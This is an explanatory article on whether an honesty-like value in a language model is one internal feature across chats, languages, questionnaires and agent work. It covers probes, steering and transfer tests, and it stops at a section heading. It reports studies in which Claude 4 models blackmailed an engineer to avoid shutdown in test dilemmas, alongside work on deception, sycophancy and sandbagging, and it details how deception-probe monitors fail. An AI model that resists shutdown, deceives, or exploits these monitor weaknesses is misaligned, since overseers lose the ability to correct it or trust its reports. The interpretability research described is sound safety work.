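# Testing from internal representations whether a language model's value is one trait across contexts

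## What is being asked when a value is called one trait?

Developers train large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to write text in keeping with certain values, such as honesty. A value here is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or ways of acting, and does not imply feelings or consciousness. The same model works in very different contexts. It chats in dozens of languages, answers questionnaires, plays characters, and acts as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a file editor. Someone who calls a model honest usually means that it is honest in all of these contexts. Researchers can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, to investigate whether the word "honest" corresponds to one thing in the model.

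Disclosing one's own mistake to the user is a small part of honesty. Suppose that in an English chat a model gets the total of someone's expenses wrong and two messages later, unprompted, writes that the earlier figure was 180 too high. In a Swahili chat, it does the same for another user. In a questionnaire, it gives five out of five to the statement "I tell users when I notice an error of mine". While sorting a folder of invoices as an agent, it accidentally overwrites a file and mentions this in its final status report. The behaviour is consistent across all four contexts, though in the questionnaire the model only describes it.

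### One feature, four habits, or a core with local parts

The one-trait claim is that the same internal feature drives the behaviour associated with a value in all the contexts in question. For example, a single feature might become active when the model has made an error that the user would want to know about, and make the model more likely to disclose it, whatever language or format the disclosure has to take.

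Four separate habits would produce the same behavior as a single trait. English conversations in the training data could have produced one habit and Swahili conversations another. The questionnaire answer could come from the many texts in which AI systems describe themselves as honest, and the line in the status report from sample reports that have a heading for problems. An intermediate possibility is a shared core with context-specific parts. One feature would represent that the model has made an error that matters to the user, and separate mechanisms in each context would set how much that counts and what a disclosure looks like.

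The accounts predict different behavior when the model enters a fifth context, such as playing a persona, a character other than its default assistant. Suppose the persona is a gruff ship's purser who gets a sum wrong. If one feature produces the value in every context, the purser should admit mistakes about as often as the assistant does, but in a gruffer tone. If the value is a set of separate habits, there is no reason to expect this beyond what role-play has in common with an ordinary English chat. They have a good deal in common, so an occasional admission would be only weak evidence against separate habits. If the contexts share a core, the purser should admit mistakes inconsistently at first, and a few training examples should bring the rate up to the usual level, because only the part specific to the new context is missing.

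Or suppose the developer retrains the model on English chats in which it keeps quiet about small slips. If one feature drives everything, the Swahili chats, the questionnaire answers and the status reports should all shift too. If the habits are separate, only the English chats should change. If they share a core, some of the change should spread to the other contexts, and how much will depend on which part the retraining altered. However, retraining could leave an existing feature intact and add a rule that blocks it in English chats, so a change limited to those chats would be weak evidence about how the model worked before.

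### Why behaviour leaves the question open

Developers do not take the single-feature picture for granted. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of current work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. (Alignment training is training meant to make a model act as its developers intend.)

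OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an example of such a failure. Researchers took three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Before the copies were trained to reason, one was trained on about 340 million tokens (words and word fragments) of invented articles and stories in which AI systems behave well. A second was trained on as much text in which they behave badly, and the third on neither. On multiple-choice questions close to this material, the copies scored in the expected order. In most of the chat tests, the "good" and "bad" copies scored about the same, and in agent tests the averages of all three did not differ significantly. The tendency that appeared in the multiple-choice answers therefore made no detectable difference in agent work. But the multiple-choice questions were also the test closest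 in subject to the training text, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between tests came from format and how much from topic. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one size of model.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report mixed evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models as agents in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. The researchers attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in the test. About 10,000 examples of good conduct lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to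 about 1%. But training on these similar dilemmas did not improve the model's results in separate automated audits.

The results so far resemble a collection of habits, but something also carried over from chat to agent work. Training on 3 million tokens of pure chats, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, improved behaviour on the agent test as much as training on about 85 million tokens of look-alike dilemmas, and did better in the audit. Other results from the same project suggest that context still mattered. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and it fell when descriptions of unneeded tools were simply added to the training chats.

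A shared core with local parts can accommodate all of these findings, but this is only weak support for it, since a picture with an adjustable core and adjustable parts can accommodate nearly anything. The training data also doesn't settle what a model will do elsewhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models each read documents about a different Model Spec, a text that sets out how a model should behave, and then gave both models identical alignment training. The models generalised to different values. Two such models could agree in the English chat, the Swahili chat, the questionnaire and the status report, but disagree when the purser speaks.

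Lindsey gives another reason to inspect a model's internal state directly instead of reading only its outputs. Models now do more of their problem-solving without showing it in their written reasoning, so people who read only outputs may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens. "Mistake" may be a single token, while the Swahili *nilikosea* ("I made a mistake") may be three or four. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from this list and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. The running sum is called the residual stream. At the word "total" in the expenses chat, an early layer might add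 information that the word is a noun, and a much later layer might add information that the figure does not match the receipts.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for a token at a given layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) says that activations hold a lot of information about the model's computation, but that people can't understand them by reading them because they are raw numbers.

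The choice of token matters because disclosing a mistake takes a sentence or more, and no single word in it is the disclosure. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* gives an example in which a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95. The researchers broke the activations down into features in two ways, token by token and after averaging the residual stream over the whole turn. The most active token-level features concerned digits and arithmetic. Averaging brought out a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what someone studying disclosure would want, but averaging also loses detail. A judge model asked to pick out a turn from a set of ten by its features succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the token-level ones.

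Most of the tests that look for a value inside a model rest on an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis: models store many properties, at least roughly, as directions. A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some property increases or decreases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the idea with cats. Inputs about different cats all lie far along the directions for "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", and so they end up near one another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) puts the hypothesis in a formula:

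h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the activation, and each c is the vector for one concept present in the text. At a suitable token in the expenses chat, one term might stand for "English", another for "money" and another for "my earlier figure was wrong".

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. The most common kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the weights were 0.6 and 0.8, the activation (2, 1) would score 2.0 and (−1, 0.5) would score −0.2. If replies that disclose an error reliably score higher than replies that conceal one, the probe has found a difference between their activations.

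Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a probe gives two disclosing replies scores of 2.1 and 0.4, and two concealing replies scores of 0.9 and −1.3. Pairing each disclosing reply with each concealing one gives four pairs. The disclosing reply scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

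Probes only read a model's activations, whereas steering alters them. Researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. The activation vector h becomes h + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength. One could add a "disclosure" direction in some runs while the agent writes its status report, subtract it in others, and count how often the report mentions the overwritten file in each case.

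Let d_English, d_Swahili, d_questionnaire and d_agent be the directions that drive disclosure in each context. If there is one feature, these are all the same vector. If there are four habits, they are four unrelated vectors. If there is a core with local parts, each is a sum, s + u, where s is the same in every context and u differs between contexts.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) judges that experiments overwhelmingly support the underlying assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It adds that models pack many features into overlapping regions of the space, so a direction derived from limited data may also pick up other things that occur alongside the target. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the hypothesis, as usually worded, is falsifiable. It argues that a claim of this kind is well defined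 only for a particular model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. This matters for the running example because English chats and agents' status reports are almost by definition different datasets. Comparing "the disclosure direction" between them means very little unless the model, the layer and the definition of disclosure stay the same.

### Readable, stored alike, causal

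People often conflate three claims when they talk about a model's honesty. The first is that, for each context, some probe can distinguish replies that disclose information from replies that conceal it. The second is that the model represents honesty along the same direction in every context. The third is that this same feature causes the behaviour in every context.

A probe can easily read from a model's activations whether a reply discloses or hides an error, because activations carry a great deal of information about the text the model is reading and writing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work in which simple probes could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining, the first long phase of learning from raw text, well before the model is trained to behave as an assistant. A model with four separate habits would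 easily pass a test of whether its behavior can be read from activations, if each habit had its own probe.

If the model stores disclosure alike in both languages, a probe trained on the English chats should also sort the Swahili replies without retraining, which researchers call transfer. But what counts as "alike" is partly a matter of choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Suppose every Swahili activation equals its English counterpart plus one fixed vector that marks the language. The model then counts as storing disclosure identically in both languages only if we ignore that shift instead of comparing the raw numbers.

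Even if a model represented "my earlier figure was wrong" along the same direction in every language, that direction might not determine whether the model discloses the error. Steering can test whether a representation causes the behavior. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a study of 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answered correctly. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The researchers traced the effect to a single feature associated with refusal, and steering against it raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature causes most of the withholding in this format, but it doesn't show whether the same feature causes withholding in open conversation or in Swahili.

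A feature can be readable from a model's internal representations without influencing its behavior. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections, its links to later parts of the network, predict whether it will steer the model. A feature that does steer the model may do so only in some contexts. If researchers find one direction that steers English chats, another that steers Swahili chats and a third that steers status reports, they have shown causation in each context, but separate habits would explain the results. The one-trait claim requires the same feature to cause the behavior in every context. This is a claim about mechanism, and it leaves aside the philosophical question of whether a trait has to rest on one mechanism.

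Which of these claims someone needs to establish depends on what they want to do. Suppose a company uses a probe trained on chat transcripts to monitor its agents for concealed mistakes. It needs the signal to be readable in the agents' work and stored the same way as in the chats, but it doesn't need to know whether the signal affects behavior. A developer who hopes that correcting the English chats will also correct the status reports needs evidence that the same signal affects behavior in both.

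## How is the internal direction for a value found, and what else might it track?

The company that monitors its agents and the developer who retrains a model on English chats both need a direction for the value. Researchers usually find one by comparing cases where the model's text expresses the value with cases where it does not. The procedure is simple, but every step can introduce something other than the value into what the direction tracks.

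### From paired cases to a direction

To study whether a model discloses its mistakes, researchers might collect pairs of chats about expenses. In one chat of each pair, the model corrects a wrong figure it gave earlier, and in the other it carries on as if the figure were right. The two chats should otherwise be as alike as possible, because the direction will also reflect any other consistent difference between them.

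In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built such pairs for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. For deception, they used each of 306 true statements as the assistant's reply twice, once after a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. They cut the last five words of each statement so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. Both replies in a pair contain the same words, so any difference in the activations over those words must come from the system prompt.

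For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, Bajwa and Poesio kept the user's message the same and changed the reply. A probe could then succeed by recognising any agreement, so they added candid replies that agree with a user who is right. These made up 29% of the candid replies, but Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether the finished probes could distinguish agreement with a false belief from agreement with a true one.

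Each case also needs a label. A model told to deceive may not do so, so researchers often have another model judge its reply. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering with character traits, kept a response only if the judge gave it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, had GPT-5 label replies as sycophantic or not, and a person who labelled a sample of 100 agreed with GPT-5 on 88% of them. Random labelling errors make the two groups more alike and so weaken the direction. Systematic errors are worse. If the judge counts every apology as a disclosure, for example, the direction will partly track apologies.

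Researchers then choose which tokens to use. Bajwa and Poesio left out the system prompt's tokens in the deception pairs because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would reveal the label, though the prompt still influences the activations of the reply. The best choice among the remaining tokens depended on the behaviour. Their sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed only near the end, so the last token worked best, and averaging over the whole reply diluted the signal. Probes for recognising conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 on new data when they used every token, compared with 0.69 when they used only the last. In an agent's status report, the sentence about the overwritten file might be one line in forty, so an average over the report would mostly reflect the other 39.

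The choice of layer also matters, because a layer that is good for reading may be a poor place to intervene. Among the model's 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio could read deception best at layer 12, sycophancy at 19 and high stakes at 20, but steering worked best at layers 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for the other two. Researchers who pick the layer after seeing the test results will report too high a score, since the best of 32 results is partly luck. If they pick the best layer separately for English and Swahili, they may compare two different stages of the computation.

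What remains is to average and subtract. The difference in means is

d = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean activation of the cases that express the value and μ₋ the mean of those that do not. Suppose again that activations had only two numbers. If two disclosing replies have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), their mean is (4, 2). If two concealing replies have (1, 2) and (1, 0), their mean is (1, 1), so d is (3, 1). A new reply with the activation (2, 2) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, which is nearer to the score of the concealing mean (4) than to that of the disclosing mean (14).

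Averaging evens out random variation between cases, and subtraction removes what the two groups share, but anything more common in one group than in the other stays in d. Baez and colleagues therefore removed the longest and shortest examples until the two groups had the same average length.

### Difference in means and logistic regression

The main alternative is logistic regression, which learns a list of weights w and a constant b such that

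p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 when the activation h comes from a case that expresses the value, and close to 0 otherwise. The weights w then serve as the direction. The difference in means depends only on where the centres of the two groups lie, whereas logistic regression looks for whatever best separates the individual cases.

Logistic regression can pull the direction w away from the property of interest. Suppose replies vary in formality whether or not they disclose anything, and the direction for formality partly overlaps with the one for disclosure. Formality then adds noise to the disclosure scores. Logistic regression can tilt w to cancel this noise, which sorts the replies better but turns w away from the disclosure direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this weakness in probes for true and false statements. In its experiments, the difference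 in means classified statements about as well as logistic regression and had more influence on the model's output.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the whole range between the two kinds of direction with the formula

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is a matrix that records how widely activations spread within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how far to ignore that spread. A very large λ gives the difference in means, while a small one corrects for the spread, much as a trained classifier does. In three models, for truthfulness and for positive sentiment, the best probes across this range of λ had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But steering with the best truthfulness probe shifted a model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference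 in means, when the side effects on unrelated text were equal. For sentiment, the best probe and the difference in means steered about equally well.

How much the method matters also depends on the value and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model. Two methods applied to the same honesty data can therefore produce noticeably different directions. Anyone who uses one method for the chats and another for the agent's reports could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between contexts.

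Neither method can separate the value from a property that always accompanies it in the data. If every disclosing reply apologises and no concealing reply does, both methods will produce a direction that mixes disclosure with apology.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

A confound is a property that varies with the value in the data and that a probe may read instead of the value. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for confounds in eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. They wrote prompts for 15 personas that reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and paired each with about 100 yes-or-no questions that the persona gets wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question in a short sentence, once as the default assistant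 and once as the persona. A judge model and then one of the researchers kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and clearly wrongly as the persona. That left 1,486 questions, or 8,916 responses.

Whether a flat-earther persona lies about the shape of the Earth depends on the definition of lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, caution that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case the statement is not a lie by their definition. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) labels the false statements of a "medieval peasant" honest, and counts it as a false alarm when a deception probe flags them. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie, so their medieval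 physician persona does lie, and a probe that flags its false statements is correct. Their practical reason is that the user reads the same falsehood either way. Their definition is more useful for testing the one-trait claim, because it lets researchers check whether a signal found in the assistant persists when the persona changes.

Most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama when each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it. These scores mean very little, because every true answer followed the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". A probe that detected only which prompt preceded the answer would score a perfect 1.

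The researchers removed this giveaway by placing the true and false answers under the same persona prompt, so the prompt can't help tell them apart. They took the true sentence the model had written as the assistant and inserted it, word for word, as the flat-earther's reply.

Several probes' scores fell sharply. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained one probe on statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and its score on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A follow-up probe, based on the method of Cooney and colleagues, adds the question "Did you lie?" after the reply and reads the activations at the model's yes or no. Its score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which is well below chance. The probe now usually ranks the falsehood as more truthful, so it must be tracking something that runs opposite to truthfulness here.

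The training data explain these results better than the inserted text does. Both probes had learned from examples in which the system prompt predicted the label. A probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset of true and false replies to the same prompt, fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. The inserted text might seem to matter because the model did not write the true answer under the persona prompt. But when the researchers placed both answers under the assistant prompt, where the false one was out of place, the follow-up probe scored 0.991 and the instruction probe 0.819.

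### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

The shared persona prompt removes one confound but reverses others. A true answer is now unlikely for the persona, contradicts the persona's belief, and goes against the instruction to play the part. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each property.

In the likelihood test, the prompt is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers and already contains many wrongly answered rounds, which makes a false answer the more probable continuation. In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and does not say whether the reply should agree with her. In the compliance test, the model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, 13, appears in round brackets and breaks this rule, while the false answer, 11, appears in square brackets and follows it.

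The researchers also trained a new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some of the training questions came with an instruction such as "always answer No", even when the correct answer was "Yes". The researchers labelled the correct answer honest even though it broke the instruction, which separated truth from both compliance and likelihood. The AUROCs for this probe and three of the earlier ones were as follows.

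| Probe and model | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe, Llama 3.3 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up probe, Llama 3.3 | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat probe, Llama 3.3 | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, Llama 3.3 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
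| Follow-up probe, Gemma 4 | 1.000 | 0.171 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

The earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. On Llama, all but one scored below 0.4, and the exception had ranked most answers the wrong way round on the original data. The new probe's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since its training data targeted these confounds. Its score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is better evidence, because its training data included no such personas. A version trained without the contrary instructions scored 0.885 under that prompt and 0.105 on the compliance test.

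A probe that passes tests for known confounds may still be misled by unknown ones. The follow-up probe on Gemma 4 passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Some other confound must have misled it, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified which. The DolusChat probe showed the opposite pattern, failing the compliance test but scoring well on the personas. The new probe gives some evidence that better training data helps, as its average over the personas never fell below 0.900 in any of the three models, but it scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

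Even a perfect score would not distinguish honesty from truth, because the new probe detects only whether a sentence agrees with what the assistant would normally say.

### Controls for later tests

The easiest control to run is a classifier that uses only the text. Baez and colleagues trained one on word frequencies in replies from Gemma 3 12B. It scored 0.97 for sycophancy about facts and 0.91 for sycophancy about opinions, and the activation probes scored only slightly higher, at 0.98 and 0.93. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets the rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

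A probe that ties with the text classifier may still read more than the wording, since a disclosure consists of words. Holding the words constant gives a sharper test. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B often denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can in fact answer. Just checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects these lies with an AUROC of 0.916. The researchers therefore also tested only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, three directions derived from honest and deceptive personas scored between 0.712 and 0.721.

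Those scores are less impressive when compared with the scores of random directions. Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of their scores extended up to 0.733 on the identical replies and 0.926 on the full dataset, so even an AUROC of 0.9 on the full dataset could be luck. A direction found by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial, scored 0.793 on the identical replies, which is better than chance. But the questions still differed, so this direction may partly track their topics.

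Steering experiments also need random directions as a control, because shifting a model's activations in any direction can change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The share of "I don't know" replies rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect on neutral text.

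Extracting a direction twice, independently, within one context shows how stable it is there. The similarity between the two results is the reliability ceiling, the most similarity anyone can expect between contexts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, extracted directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. When he changed only the tasks and kept the wording of the contrasting prompts, two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When he changed the wording, the similarity dropped to 0.3749. Researchers who change only the tasks will therefore set the ceiling far too high. An English and a Swahili disclosure direction with a similarity of 0.4 would then look very different, although directions from two English wordings might be no more similar.

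Finally, the test data should include cases where the value and the suspected confound would give opposite labels. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. When she rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a test, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When she retrained it on all four combinations of purpose and format, the error rate fell to 7.2%. But both sets of ordinary requests came from the same collection of chats, so the retrained probe may have learned to recognise that source.

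For the agent's status reports, the most obvious alternative is that the direction tracks the heading for problems instead of the value. A fair test would include reports that have the heading but don't mention the overwritten file, and reports that mention the file without such a heading.

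## What does it show when a probe works in a new context?

The most common way to compare two contexts is to test whether a probe trained in one also works in the other. If a probe trained on English chats also sorts the Swahili chats and the agent's status reports, that result alone doesn't show that one feature carries disclosure in all three. Nor is a failure to transfer enough to show that the model has separate habits.

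### The transfer matrix

Researchers usually arrange the probes' scores in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training context and a column for each test context. Here is an invented example for disclosure, using AUROCs.

| Trained on | Tested on English chats | Tested on Swahili chats | Tested on agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chats | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Swahili chats | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
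| Agent reports | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The diagonal cells, from top left to bottom right, test each probe on new examples from its own context. They show only that disclosure is readable in each context. The other cells measure transfer, and the fair comparison is within a column, where the test set is the same, because some test sets are harder than others. For example, the Swahili probe's 0.90 on English chats should be compared with the English probe's 0.97 on those chats.

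In this example, the two chat probes are nearly interchangeable, and neither does much better than guessing on the agent's reports. The agent probe does somewhat better on the chats. This could happen if the English chats contained an easy extra cue, such as an apology, that the reports lack. A cell well below 0.5 would mean a probe ranks cases backwards, as the follow-up probe did under the shared persona prompt.

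If one feature drove disclosure everywhere and each probe had found it, every cell would be close to the diagonal cell in its column. If disclosure came from four unrelated habits, the off-diagonal cells would be near 0.5. If it came from a shared core plus parts specific to each context, they would fall somewhere in between. The first prediction depends heavily on each probe having found the shared feature.

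### When the ranking transfers but the alarm does not

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a company that monitors its agents needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose disclosing replies in English chats score 3 and 2, concealing ones score 0 and −1, and the alarm sounds for any score below 1. In the agent's reports, every score is 3 lower, so the disclosing reports score 0 and −1 and the concealing ones −3 and −4. The AUROC is still 1, but the alarm sounds for every report.

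A shift like this arises whenever the new context adds a fixed vector c to the activations, because

w·(h + c) = w·h + w·c

and the last term is the same for every case. Moving the threshold to −2 fixes the alarm, but the company needs some reports from the new context to know where to put it.

Apollo Research's instruction probe also did worse in a new context in *Did you lie?*, where researchers trained models to hide a behaviour or belief, such as an assumption that the user is female. The probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these trained ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it lets through, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe still often ranked lies above honest replies, but its threshold for flagging a lie had become nearly useless. In *What Do Compliance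 Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a direction for rule-breaking on datasets they hadn't used to make it. The average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for directions made from the test dataset itself, but a threshold carried over between domains raised the false-alarm rate to between 77% and 94%.

Changing a probe's threshold can't help if the probe no longer ranks positive examples above negative ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes probes trained on one of two safety benchmarks and tested on the other, using models that process images and text. Their AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on the target benchmark. Resetting the threshold brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of the hazards.

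### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough transfer study of honesty so far. It uses true and false statements of five kinds: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical. The first four kinds had about 1,200 statements each, presented to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as its own replies to "Please tell me a fact". For the ethical kind, a user described an action and the reply was a judgment of whether it was wrong.

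They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. In the matching honest cases, the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish them just by detecting agreement.

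For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this set because they break the user's expectation. That label is debatable, but the set helps distinguish a probe for literal truth, which should rank the statements almost perfectly backwards, from a probe for meeting the user's expectation, which should rank them correctly.

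Every probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain, and probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another. For example, the probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed. The truth probes also transferred, though unevenly, to some existing tests of role-played lying, concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

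The good scores among the five kinds of truth are weaker evidence than they look. Four of the sets share a prompt and consist of single sentences, so transfer between them involves a change of subject but hardly any change of format. Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and type of probe that gave the best transfer among these same five sets. The sycophancy set differs from them in subject, format and who is under pressure, and we can't tell from its score of 0.55 which difference mattered. Format alone seems unlikely to explain the low score, since the ethical judgements also have their own format and transferred well.

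A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe, including on both kinds of lying. So a single direction could read truthfulness in every domain, and the poor scores arose because training on separate domains had not found one.

A single direction can read disclosure in every context even if the contexts share no feature. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and disclosing a mistake raised the first in English chats and the second in agent reports. A probe trained on English chats, with weights (1, 0), would be useless on the reports. A probe trained on both contexts could learn weights (1, 1) and sort both perfectly, although the model has two unrelated features. Real activations have several thousand dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for a probe to add up four separate habits in this way. Ying and colleagues raise this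 possibility, and they define truth directions only by what can be read from them, but the claim that a value is one trait requires more evidence than a readable direction.

### Erasing what is general and what is specific

Ying and colleagues used two erasure procedures to find out how general the directions are. The first builds on iterative nullspace projection, which finds a direction, removes it from the activations and then looks for another. If v is a direction of length 1, the removal is

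h′ = h − (h·v)v

For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the score h·v is 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. If the direction is removed from every activation in this way, the old probe always scores 0, and a new probe has to use other directions.

In the first stage, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the model's representations, and trained another. They repeated this until they had five directions at right angles to one another, each of which worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading cases. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. In the second stage, they trained probes on one domain at a time, using what remained of the representations. Most of these probes still worked in their own domain but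 performed close to chance in the others.

The second procedure, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict a given label, while changing the activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, as expected. Probes for the other kinds still classified statements of their own kind perfectly, but each now transferred to some kinds and failed on others, depending on which kind had been erased. The researchers then fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results. It assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six kinds of truth, and little to a single universal direction or to directions specific to one kind.

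Good transfer can mislead, just as bad transfer can, because two contexts can share one direction while each also has directions of its own. A probe that finds the shared direction won't reveal the others. Transfer between definitions and facts scored 0.99, which suggests that the model stores both along a single direction, but after all linear information about one kind was erased, the model's activations could still be used to classify the other.

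However, some of the specific directions may have little to do with truth. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the statements for four of the five kinds, so a direction that works only for fiction might reflect how Gemini tends to falsify a sentence about a film. Testing on unseen statements from the same set wouldn't reveal this.

### The general direction steers worse

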